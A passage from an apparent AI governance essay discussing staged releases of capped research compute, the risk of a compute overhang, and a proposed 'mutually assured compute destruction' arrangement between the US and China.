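Companies could avoid the sudden jump by raising the research share in stages. If each stage raised research compute by half, it would speed up research by about 22%, and four stages would take a company's research share from 15% back to 64%. The AI Futures Project already wants to adjust compute shares according to measured capabilities, which would allow these stages. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't give people the most time in the critical range of capabilities. Its proposed hard cap on research compute would also prevent much of the overhang, since new chips couldn't add to it.

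These safeguards work only if the company or government can choose when to speed up. Under the domestic plan, the most likely reason to lift the cap is that China is catching up, and a government in that position won't want to go through four careful stages. It would release the stored compute just as it was putting speed ahead of safety. A model-age rule that stayed in force after the cap ended would help, unless the government dropped both.

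For an agreement with China, the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes data centres located or built so that, if a country broke the agreement, others could disable or destroy the chips before it used them to start its own intelligence explosion. This addresses the danger directly, and the threat might deter both sides. But each government would have to leave some of its most valuable infrastructure open to attack, and a rival might destroy it because of a false alarm. The overhang from a cap of a year or so is probably too small to justify that, but a pause of five or ten years would need either something as drastic or a limit on building the chips.
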